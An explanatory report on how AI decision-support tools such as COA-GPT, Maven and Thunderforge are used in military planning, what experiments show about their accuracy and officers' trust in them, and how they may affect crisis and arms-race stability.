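# AI decision support in military planning and the stability of strategic competition

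## What is military decision support, and what does stability mean?

Military decision support is the work of helping commanders and political leaders choose what their forces should do. Staff officers do most of this work, and they have used computers for part of it for decades. A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker analyses, forecasts or recommendations but does not itself order action. This separates it from an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*). The distinction has limits, because decision-support systems often influence decisions significantly even though they do not "make" them, as the International Committee of the Red Cross notes in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*.

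Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to these systems. This includes large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write plans and act through other software. Rival states are doing the same at the same time, which raises two questions. The first is whether the better-equipped side gains a decisive edge, meaning one large enough to settle a conflict and not just win some of its battles. The second is whether competition between the rivals becomes more dangerous.

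### How a staff makes a plan

Suppose a country holds an island 200 kilometres off its coast. A rival claims the island and has begun naval exercises nearby, and the garrison has supplies for thirty days. The government tells its military headquarters to deliver 4,000 tonnes of food, fuel and ammunition to the island. A NATO staff would plan this operation using the seven steps in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026).

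The first two steps define the task. On receiving the order, the headquarters works out how much time it has. As a guide, it should spend no more than a third of that time on its own decision, because the ship captains and airfield commanders below it have to plan too. In mission analysis, the staff then reduces the order to one sentence on who must do what, when, where and why. In this example, the joint force must land 4,000 tonnes on the island within 25 days so that the garrison can hold out. The staff also writes down its limits, such as an instruction not to fire first.

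The staff drafts courses of action only after that. A course of action is a candidate plan for reaching a military objective, which the staff will compare with others before the commander chooses. Intelligence officers first describe the rival's most likely course of action (coastguard ships shadow and obstruct the supply vessels, say) and its most dangerous one (submarines sink the vessels, and troops land while the garrison is short of shells). The staff then proposes its own, such as a single large convoy under escort, dozens of small fast boats over many nights, or an airlift.

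Each draft has to pass five tests. It must be possible with the time, space and resources available. Its likely gains must justify its likely losses. It must be complete, it must differ enough from the other drafts to be a real alternative, and it must accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance. The airlift fails the first test. If a transport aircraft carries 20 tonnes, delivering 4,000 tonnes in 25 days takes 200 landings, or eight a day. The island's short runway can handle only four a day, so the staff has to rework the idea or drop it.

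The staff tests the two surviving drafts in a wargame, a structured simulation of conflict in which players make decisions and face the consequences within the game. Some officers play their own side, and others form the red team, the people or software that play the adversary to test a plan. Each cycle of play consists of an action, a reaction and a counter-action. For example, the convoy sails, the red team declares an inspection zone and parks coastguard ships across the route, and the convoy must turn back, push through or wait. A referee adjudicates, or decides the result of these moves, and the next cycle starts from that outcome. Ideally the staff plays each draft against both of the enemy's courses of action, which takes four games.

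The players in this exercise have already found a situation nobody had planned for, in which a captain at sea may have only minutes to decide whether to force his way past a coastguard ship. The staff can now ask the government for instructions before anyone sails. The exercise is mainly useful for finding such moments. NATO cautions that the results neither validate nor invalidate a course of action, and success against colleagues playing the enemy is weak evidence that a plan will work.

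The staff then compares the drafts, using words, scores or rankings, against criteria the commander set earlier, and recommends one. The commander may accept it, modify it, merge it with another or have the staff develop a new one. In the last step, the staff turns the commander's choice into a detailed plan, which it keeps revising as circumstances change.

### What software did before language models, and what they add

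Such a plan depends partly on quantities, such as tonnages, distances and runway capacity, and partly on guesses about what people will do. Software took over calculating the quantities early, and scheduling after that. Traditional decision-support systems follow fixed rules and return the same output for the same input. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of using a simple formula to calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. For decades the US Air Force has used a program called the Theater Battle Management Core System to build its air tasking order, the document that assigns a day's missions. Yet the full planning cycle behind that order still takes 72 hours, and *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes staffs choosing and ranking targets in spreadsheets and slides that they struggle to keep consistent with each other.

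Combat models were more ambitious, since they tried to work out who would win. The best-known family descends from the English engineer Frederick Lanchester, who early in the twentieth century wrote the losses of two armies as a pair of equations:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

A and B are the numbers still fighting on each side, and a and b are the rates at which one fighter on side A or side B puts opponents out of action. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, so side A wins a fight to the finish if aA² exceeds bB² at the start. A side's strength therefore grows with the square of its numbers, and an army twice the size of its opponent wins unless the opponent's soldiers are individually at least four times as effective.

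Real battles do not fit such models neatly, and Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes attempts to improve them. Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel, added terms for leadership, training, morale and surprise, but South African mathematicians later found discrepancies in his formula. In 1985, Joshua Epstein proposed a dynamic model for judging how NATO should spend its resources. A US Congress publication of 1988 concluded that neither Epstein's model nor any other quantitative method could predict the outcome of a real conflict, because leadership, morale and tactical competence are hard to measure. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, cite research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Commanders still receive such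 models as aids to thinking.

Computers have also been used for warning. In the 1980s the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, or PFIAB, described it in a secret 1990 report. The program was meant to measure the balance of strength between the two sides objectively, and to warn when the Soviet position had declined so far that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program that helped* quotes the report on the size of the database, "over 40,000 weighted elements", and on how heavily the Soviets depended on the model during the war scare of those years. Objectivity would have been hard to achieve, because people had to choose the weights.

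Each older tool answered one kind of question from structured data, but a general-purpose language model can take in the harbour master's reports as he wrote them, draft half a dozen ways of supplying the island, play the rival's admiral and then write the orders. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of a modern AI decision-support system: it takes in data of every kind, generates information suited to each user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares a common picture, and exchanges data directly with other military systems. Automating steps in carrying out a decision comes close to breaking the condition that decision support "does not itself order action", although in their artillery example a human approves each order before the software sends it. By early 2026 every US combatant command, a top-level headquarters responsible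 for a region or a function, held licences for one such system, Maven.

A tool with many uses is also harder to test. Probasco and colleagues do not object in principle to using language models for decision support, but they worry about the all-purpose "battle buddy" that some vendors have demonstrated. Nobody can validate a tool for every request an officer might type, and an interface that converses like a colleague encourages officers to make requests it hasn't been tested on.

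### Tactical, operational and strategic decisions

Military doctrine sorts decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern particular engagements, such as how escorts should screen a convoy against submarines. Operational decisions join engagements into a campaign, such as the sequence of convoys over several months, their air cover and the ports they use. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders decide what they want and what they will risk for it. They have to judge whether an island is worth a war, whether allies would help and whether there is a settlement both sides could accept.

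Evidence about one level supports few conclusions about another unless an argument connects them, partly because the levels pose different kinds of problems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Navies can repeatedly test how far a torpedo runs, which is a matter of physics, but the question of whether a rival's leaders would sooner back down or fight may come up only once in a generation. Tactical problems also involve human interactions, but they depend more on physics and they recur.

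The other reason is that success at one level may not lead to success at the next. During the Vietnam War, the US Defense Department under Robert McNamara used the count of enemy dead as a measure of progress. Gallitelli writes that units inflated the figures to please their superiors, and that even accurate figures would not have measured how determined the Viet Cong were to go on, which was what Washington needed to know. In a later study, only 2 per cent of American commanders called the count an effective measure of success. Similarly, a trial in which AI halves the time needed to schedule supply ships is evidence that AI can speed up scheduling, but it doesn't show whether the government was right to send the ships.

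### Competition, surprise and escalation

Strategic competition is the long contest between states for power and security, mostly without fighting. NATO describes it as a continuum on which relations between nations mix cooperation, rivalry, confrontation and armed conflict. The island's owner and its rival may trade with each other throughout.

Governments expect AI to help them in this contest. Probasco and colleagues collected their statements: Japan aims to speed up decision-making with AI by 2027, NATO wants "cognitive superiority", and a Russian text expresses the hope of "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". The Russian hope is the least realistic, because more data cannot remove all uncertainty. Someone who has tossed a fair coin ten thousand times knows the odds almost exactly but still cannot predict the next toss, and an opponent, unlike a coin, can try to be unpredictable.

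Planners most want to avoid strategic surprise, which is an attack or other major move that the victim failed to expect or prepare for and that has consequences for the whole conflict. An ambush of the convoy would be an ordinary surprise, while a landing on the mainland when every ship and aircraft was busy with the convoy would be a strategic one. An attack that the victim saw coming can still be a strategic surprise if the victim wasn't ready for it.

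Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, and an escalation ladder lists the possible steps in order. For the island, the rungs might be shadowing ships, inspecting them, blockading the island, sinking a vessel, striking ports on the mainland and threatening nuclear use. In a real crisis, the two sides may not agree on which rung they are on. Researchers at CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, point out that apparently routine preparations for a possible war can interfere with the political steps meant to prevent it, and that armed forces' wish to exploit surprise and achieve decisive effects early adds further pressure.

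### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three meanings of "stability" in use in this field. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Christopher Ford, an American arms-control official, writes on his site New Paradigms Forum that his definition includes the incentives major powers have to use any military coercion directly against each other. The narrow meaning is useful because it isolates one cause of war, so one can ask whether a given weapon or tool strengthens that cause.

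Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first out of fear of being attacked. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two states are disputing an island, and each has missiles that could destroy the other's fleet in harbour. Neither government wants a war, but both know that whoever shoots first keeps its ships. Each then has a reason to shoot simply because the other has one. Schelling claimed that such a fear can break relations that are already close to breaking, for whatever reason. He did not claim that this is the main way wars begin.

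Acton restricts his definition to nuclear weapons, though the logic applies to any force that does much better by striking first. He also counts incentives that a side merely perceives, which Cold War analysts tended to neglect. They built elaborate models of silo hardness and missile accuracy but left out emotion, misperception, poor communication and bad advice, which they could not quantify. Decision support affects stability mostly through the factors they left out.

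Arms-race stability is the absence of pressure to build up forces. Acton sees it as the same phenomenon as crisis stability, on a longer timescale. A state that fears a first strike can raise the alert level of its forces within hours or days, as China did in October 1969 when Defence Minister Lin Biao thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. Over months it can move weapons it already has, and over years it can build more. In one of Acton's cases, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned early in 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. The news appears to have helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba.

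One kind of stability can nevertheless improve while the other worsens. A state that spends ten years putting its missiles on submarines has joined an arms race, but it then has less reason to panic in a crisis because an enemy can no longer destroy those missiles in a single strike. Better planning tools might likewise calm a crisis while giving both sides a reason to spend more on them. The tools might also do harm without giving either side a real advantage, if one government comes to believe that its rival plans better and that waiting will make matters worse.

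## What do the AI planning tools do, and who uses them?

A government worried that its rival is planning better must first find out what the rival's software does and whether anyone relies on it. Most public information is about American systems, and much of it comes from press offices and contractors, whose announcements often don't distinguish what a tool does now from what it is expected to do later. Still, the published designs are similar enough that one can describe a typical system before asking who has one.

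### How a planning system works

Suppose the headquarters that must land 4,000 tonnes on the island has such a system. An officer types in the mission, the deadline and the instruction not to fire first, and the system starts by gathering information. A language model turns the request into searches. Ordinary databases return doctrine, intelligence reports and lists of ships, aircraft and stores, and enforce limits on who may see what. The model then reads the results, including free-text reports that older software could not use, and picks out the passages relevant to the plan.

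Errors at this stage are mostly mundane. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied how the US Army supplies its artillery with ammunition, and they report that units' supply returns have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. They add that much of the other data exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, and they rate access to it as a bigger obstacle than writing the software. If the port's file still shows a crane as working when it broke last week, every plan the system drafts will assume that ships can be unloaded faster than they can.

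Next the system drafts courses of action, often with several agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with a task and access to other software. Thunderforge, a Pentagon prototype, has agents that criticise war plans from the standpoint of different domains, such as land, sea and air, and flag weaknesses that human planners have overlooked, according to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an extract from the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. For the island, one agent might plan the convoy and another the airlift, while a third looks for faults in both plans.

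Conventional software should do the arithmetic, because it will compare 200 landings with a runway limit of four a day correctly every time. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model performs a limited number of operations for each fragment of text it produces, and so cannot be accurate on tasks that need more. This is a weak objection to planning systems, since a model can work through a long problem in many steps and can pass calculations to another program, but it is a good reason to make sure that the system does pass them on.

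Draft plans can also read well but be absurd. Goodman, an official on the Thunderforge project, gives the example of a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Mapping software can catch that error, but not an unstated assumption that the rival's coastguard stops patrolling at night. A critic agent built on the same language model may well make the same assumption.

The drafts then go into a simulated conflict. A conventional simulator moves the ships, tracks their fuel and uses physics to calculate who detects and damages whom. The enemy's moves come from a fixed script, a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error over many simulated games), or a second language model told to act as the rival's commander. Wrong missile data will distort the result. A simulated enemy that acts in ways that help the plan succeed will also distort it, and this is harder to notice.

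Some designers also let a language model adjudicate. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tried this in November 2025, in its first AI-enabled wargame experiment. The centre reported in *From Strategy to Code* (2025) that when the AI ran a whole game by itself, the story stayed coherent but the procedure failed at critical points. In a later round, staff gave the AI the rules in a structured format, and it followed them much better.

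Finally, the system scores the results and returns them to the staff. Conventional software counts and averages, while the language model writes the summary and can later put the chosen plan into the format of an order. Someone has to decide beforehand how many lost ships a week's delay is worth, and a different answer can reverse the ranking. Running more simulations can't settle that question, and if the data are wrong, as with the broken crane, more runs only make the wrong answer more precise.

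Dan Tadross of Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge, expects such systems to move the officer from being "in the loop", managing a single process, to being "on the loop", judging the options that the agents generate. This saves the officer time, but the officer sees fewer of the steps where an error could enter.

### COA-GPT, an early published example

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), from the US Army's research laboratory, is a simple version of this design. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model far weaker than those of late 2026. It skipped the retrieval step and put a small amount of doctrine directly into the prompt, consisting of a list of forms of manoeuvre, such as the flank attack, and the basic kinds of attack and defence. The prompt also told the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, all tests a human staff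 would apply. The model therefore wrote both the plan and the case for it, and the independent checks were a human reviewer and a simulation.

The simulation was a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. The model ordered each unit either to move to a point and attack anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit, and the unit followed that order until the battle ended. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed or retreating across a bridge.

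Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and ran each plan ten times. Working from text alone and without human help, COA-GPT had a higher average score than the earlier AI systems built for this scenario. It wrote a plan in seconds, whereas the best earlier system had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After human feedback, the best version's average score was 3.4 per cent below that of a human expert playing with mouse and keyboard.

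The model's success was partly due to the feedback, which consisted of the same two instructions every time. The model carried out a good tactical idea that a person had supplied in those instructions, which was to send most of the force in two groups against the enemy's artillery.

COA-GPT also lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because it gave orders only once, at the start, while the human and the other programs could adjust throughout. The score only partly reflects these losses. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys one enemy and is then destroyed earns 10 points, the same as a unit that crosses and survives without firing.

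The biggest limitation is that the enemy never reacted to the plan, which made the test easy. The game's built-in program moved the defenders to fixed positions at the crossings, where they waited and fired at whatever came into range, and a single air unit flew a fixed patrol. The paper leaves more realistic opponents for future work.

Two years later, COA-GPT is still an experiment. The Army tried it in July 2026 at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise in California (U.S. Army, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, 2026). Officers can now show the software what they want by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap its components without rebuilding it. The laboratory still has to work out how such a tool changes the jobs of a planning staff.

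### Systems in daily use

Maven Smart System is the clearest example of military AI in daily use. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, and its main contractor is the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Maven brings many kinds of data onto one map. At Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and people check the labels. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike a target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

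The United States used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Central Command confirmed using a range of AI tools in the campaign. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, and CSIS infers from this that Maven would have about 80,000 users a year later. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget.

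Most of this evidence is about targeting. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has described Maven as going from a target to "a course of action", but there the phrase means something like which aircraft should hit which building, not a whole plan. The language models inside Maven may also help with whole plans, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for Maven's use in strikes. Sean Batir, a former technology chief on the programme, says the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, and a Palantir demonstration from 2023 showed an assistant proposing some.

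Maven also illustrates the risk of a military depending on one supplier. Its language model was Claude, made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally, according to Vincent (2026) in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

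The dispute disrupted work at Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China and had integrated AI throughout its headquarters more than a year earlier. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it's working to adjust* (2026) quotes Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, as saying that the command was speeding up existing plans to become "model-neutral". When the model changes, staff who have learned where the old one goes wrong must learn this again for the new one.

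GenAI.mil has far more users than Maven but much less to do with war plans. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 as a portal to commercial chatbots for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. By the summer of 2026 it had 1.5 million users (Nichols, 2026, *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*). Google's Gemini came first, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. The models are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, so people use them for policy papers, logistics documents and travel forms. A serious plan for defending the island would be classified, so the number of GenAI.mil users is poor evidence of how many officers plan operations with AI.

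### Prototypes, launches and plans

Thunderforge is closer to full planning. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract to build Thunderforge for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Microsoft supplies language models and Anduril supplies simulation software. Its intended uses include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre, according to Defense One (2025).

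In May 2025, Indo-Pacific Command was preparing to use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff fights a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). Stephenson said then that the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action, and hoped that AI would eventually help it understand how a battle was going. *IEEE Spectrum* reported that the command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that June, when the project was still at an early stage.

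Since then, the available results have come from the seller, Scale AI. Its advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises "real-world results" from both commands. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reported that the Pentagon awarded the company a $500 million contract in May 2026 for sifting data and assisting decisions, five times the value of the previous deal. The contract shows that the Pentagon wants more from the company, but not that either command now writes its war plans with Thunderforge, so the evidence supports calling Thunderforge a tested prototype.

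The Pentagon launched a newer tool, Agent Network, on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are building the tool with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon intends it for operational planning as well as targeting, and that the Pentagon says it will not select or strike targets by itself.

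The same announcement includes a commitment to testing throughout development and fielding, so "launched" here does not mean proven in service. Speed also does not measure how good the options are. A Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that many offices were enthusiastically building their own agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

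The Air Force wants AI on both sides of its wargames. Thomas Lawhead, a senior Air Force official, explained in Heckmann (2026), *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*, that a game now takes six months to a year to prepare and weeks to play, with people sitting around a table after each move to decide who won. Lawhead called the result a "Monte Carlo" of one. A Monte Carlo study repeats a simulation many times with random variations to see how often each outcome occurs, so running a game once doesn't show how typical its outcome is.

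In November 2025 the Department of the Air Force sent industry a request for information, *HAF/A5 Advanced Wargaming and Simulation Technologies for Integrated Force Design* (2025). It describes simulations that would run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, with an autonomous agent representing every unit. Other agents, trained by reinforcement learning, would imitate the adversary and could play against people or each other. The simulation would pause at turning points and show the commander outcomes drawn from millions of possible branches. The request was market research and did not commit the department to buying anything. In April 2026 the department added that it did not intend to invite proposals.

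The Air Force built its own system, WarMatrix, and first used it in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part and played through more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of war, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. A simulator running at 10,000 times real time would simulate six days in under a minute. The participants presumably spent most of the two weeks deciding what to do, which a faster simulator would not shorten. The Air Force says human judgement remained central to both planning and adjudication.

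The Air Force is still only planning to use AI players for both sides of its wargames. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, said the tools for exploring American courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side" and that the service would use them for both. He also hoped AI personas of commanders might help represent the fog of war, which he said the Air Force does not really know how to put into a game.

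### NATO, China and Russia

CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, so the alliance has at least some access to a system in daily operation. NATO's own work on AI wargaming is at the trial stage, with trials like the one in Norway. In early 2026, officers from Indo-Pacific Command, US Forces Japan and allied countries met in Tokyo to assess new simulation and wargaming tools, according to *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Advances Readiness Through Strategic Industry Collaboration* (Prohaska, 2026).

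American planners care most about China, but the public evidence there is much weaker. Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, two American organisations that track Chinese technology, reported that Chinese companies are developing AI for military decision-making and combat simulation, and that some have sold products to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They infer that the PLA is bringing increasingly capable AI into its systems. That is reasonable, but a purchase doesn't show that any headquarters relies on the product. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe Ukraine's and Israel's "adoption" of named systems, mostly for targeting, but only China's "experimentation" with strategic and tactical decision support.

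The PLA's own writings need the same careful reading as the COA-GPT paper. A Chinese analyst who read only the conclusions of Goecks and Waytowich could accurately report that the US Army had a planner that works in seconds and nearly matches a human expert, but would miss that the enemy in the test stood still and that the Army was still experimenting two years later. Similarly, a PLA author who reports a fast planner or a successful simulated commander is describing a research result. Showing that the system is in service requires separate evidence, such as use in exercises by ordinary staffs. Outsiders also cannot check PLA systems against wartime use, as they can with Maven, because China has not fought a major regional conflict in recent years.

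Russia's hope of eliminating uncertainty is weaker evidence still, since an aim does not reveal what software a headquarters has installed.

American commanders are moving ahead without waiting for better evidence. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads Indo-Pacific Command, said in 2025 that the United States was in a race with China, and that whoever used better models faster and more widely would win. Yet in November 2026 the US Air Force, despite its access to secret intelligence, was still working with the intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI in war.

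## Do staffs plan better with AI?

Admiral Paparo's view that the side using better models will win assumes that a headquarters plans better with them than without. The US Air Force has come closest to measuring this. In 2025 it held three two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each brought software developers together with officers who direct air battles. In the first, in April, participants had to produce working software from scratch, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*.

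### Faster plans, and many more of them

In the August experiment, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams of people working alone (Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*). The Department of War adds that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that their accuracy was on a par with people's. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though the department says that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a cooler account than the official press release. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.)

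Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At thirty seconds each, an officer would need two and a half hours to review the options for one problem, so this many options would help a commander only if software also did most of the sorting.

The September experiment was closer to a planning staff's work, because the tools had to write courses of action. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied the tools, and American, Canadian and British officers used them in a simulated battle. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for tankers, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the tools took under a minute to write plans that allowed for risk, fuel, timing and routes, while people typically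 took about 19 minutes. With the best tool, 97 per cent of the plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote.

That comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Henley gives no scores for the other tools and doesn't explain who judged the plans or by what standard. The simulation also left out most of the weather, which organisers added by hand as closed airfields and delays. One of the officers, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, began as a sceptic and came to trust the tools more, but she described some of their plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her something to build on.

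A fairer test would compare officers who have the software with officers who don't. The Royal Australian Air Force summarises a DASH result of this kind, which showed a real gain in quantity. People with AI dealt with twice as many operational problems and produced three times as many solutions, and the quality of their decisions did not fall.

There is similar evidence from targeting, where the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Scale AI advertises 36 per cent faster planning, but this is a seller's claim, and it means little unless one knows which staffs the company timed, on what task and against what alternative.

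All of these are tactical or, at most, operational tasks with a fairly clear standard of success, such as whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach its target. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that machines can replace human decision-makers where a problem is well defined and relevant data are plentiful, but that such cases are rare in war.

### Do officers trust the advice too much?

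If 97 per cent of a tool's plans are workable, a commander who looks at ten of them has about a one in four chance of seeing at least one unworkable plan, assuming faults are independent. Somebody has to notice the faulty plan, and the usual worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made the failures worse. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite good reason to think it better than one's own judgement.

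The most realistic experiments found aversion to AI. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military's decision-support system for targeting. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

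Shereshevsky himself warns against relying heavily on one study. A reader commenting on Bruce Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026) asked whether the personnel behaved more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. It is also hard to say how much aversion would be too much, because officers who prefer a human source are mistaken only if that source is no more reliable than the machine.

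Other experiments measured whether people followed wrong advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to identify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI changed their answer on an algorithm's advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

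*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 civilians from the first survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent. Those shares are low partly because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of civilians would follow it, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

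The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and concludes that aversion is much the more common error, which is doubtful. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but their total for the cadets, 516, is almost the same as the number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent with an algorithm = 519). The count therefore seems to include cadets who had the right answer and kept it when the algorithm agreed. Treating them as having rejected advice would greatly exaggerate aversion.

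The finding about wrong advice looks sounder, but it also has limits. The civilians took part in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the cadets three years later. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military today. Identifying an aircraft in ten seconds is also very different from judging a campaign plan over an afternoon. The experiment could not test errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the software did not include it. These errors may be more serious for a planning staff than following wrong advice. Officers can examine every plan the software lists and still never think of using small boats at night if that option is not on the list.

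Evidence on higher-level decisions is thinner. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what makes them trust AI in strategic decisions. These officers are a suitable group to survey, but a survey of trust cannot show whether they would catch a bad recommendation.

Experiments on individuals also leave out the organisation that gives them orders. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israeli forces checked the output of their targeting systems closely until policy changed in October 2023, and much less afterwards. One person told reporters that "we put everything into automated systems". Kahn and her co-authors think that early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender, one of the systems, reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.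 On either account, the amount of checking depended on policy, so one officer's caution makes little difference if headquarters has already decided that speed matters more.

### Why bad advice gets through

Models do worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. Probasco and her co-authors note that software that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail in 2020 because the pandemic had changed people's habits. They add that a model trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston may not work in Germany, where the landscape is different. War changes conditions at least as abruptly, and the enemy tries to hide whatever would help the model adjust. If a tool has learned from peacetime sailings how long a supply ship takes to unload at an island port, its estimates will be wrong once the island is under blockade and half the dock workers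 have left.

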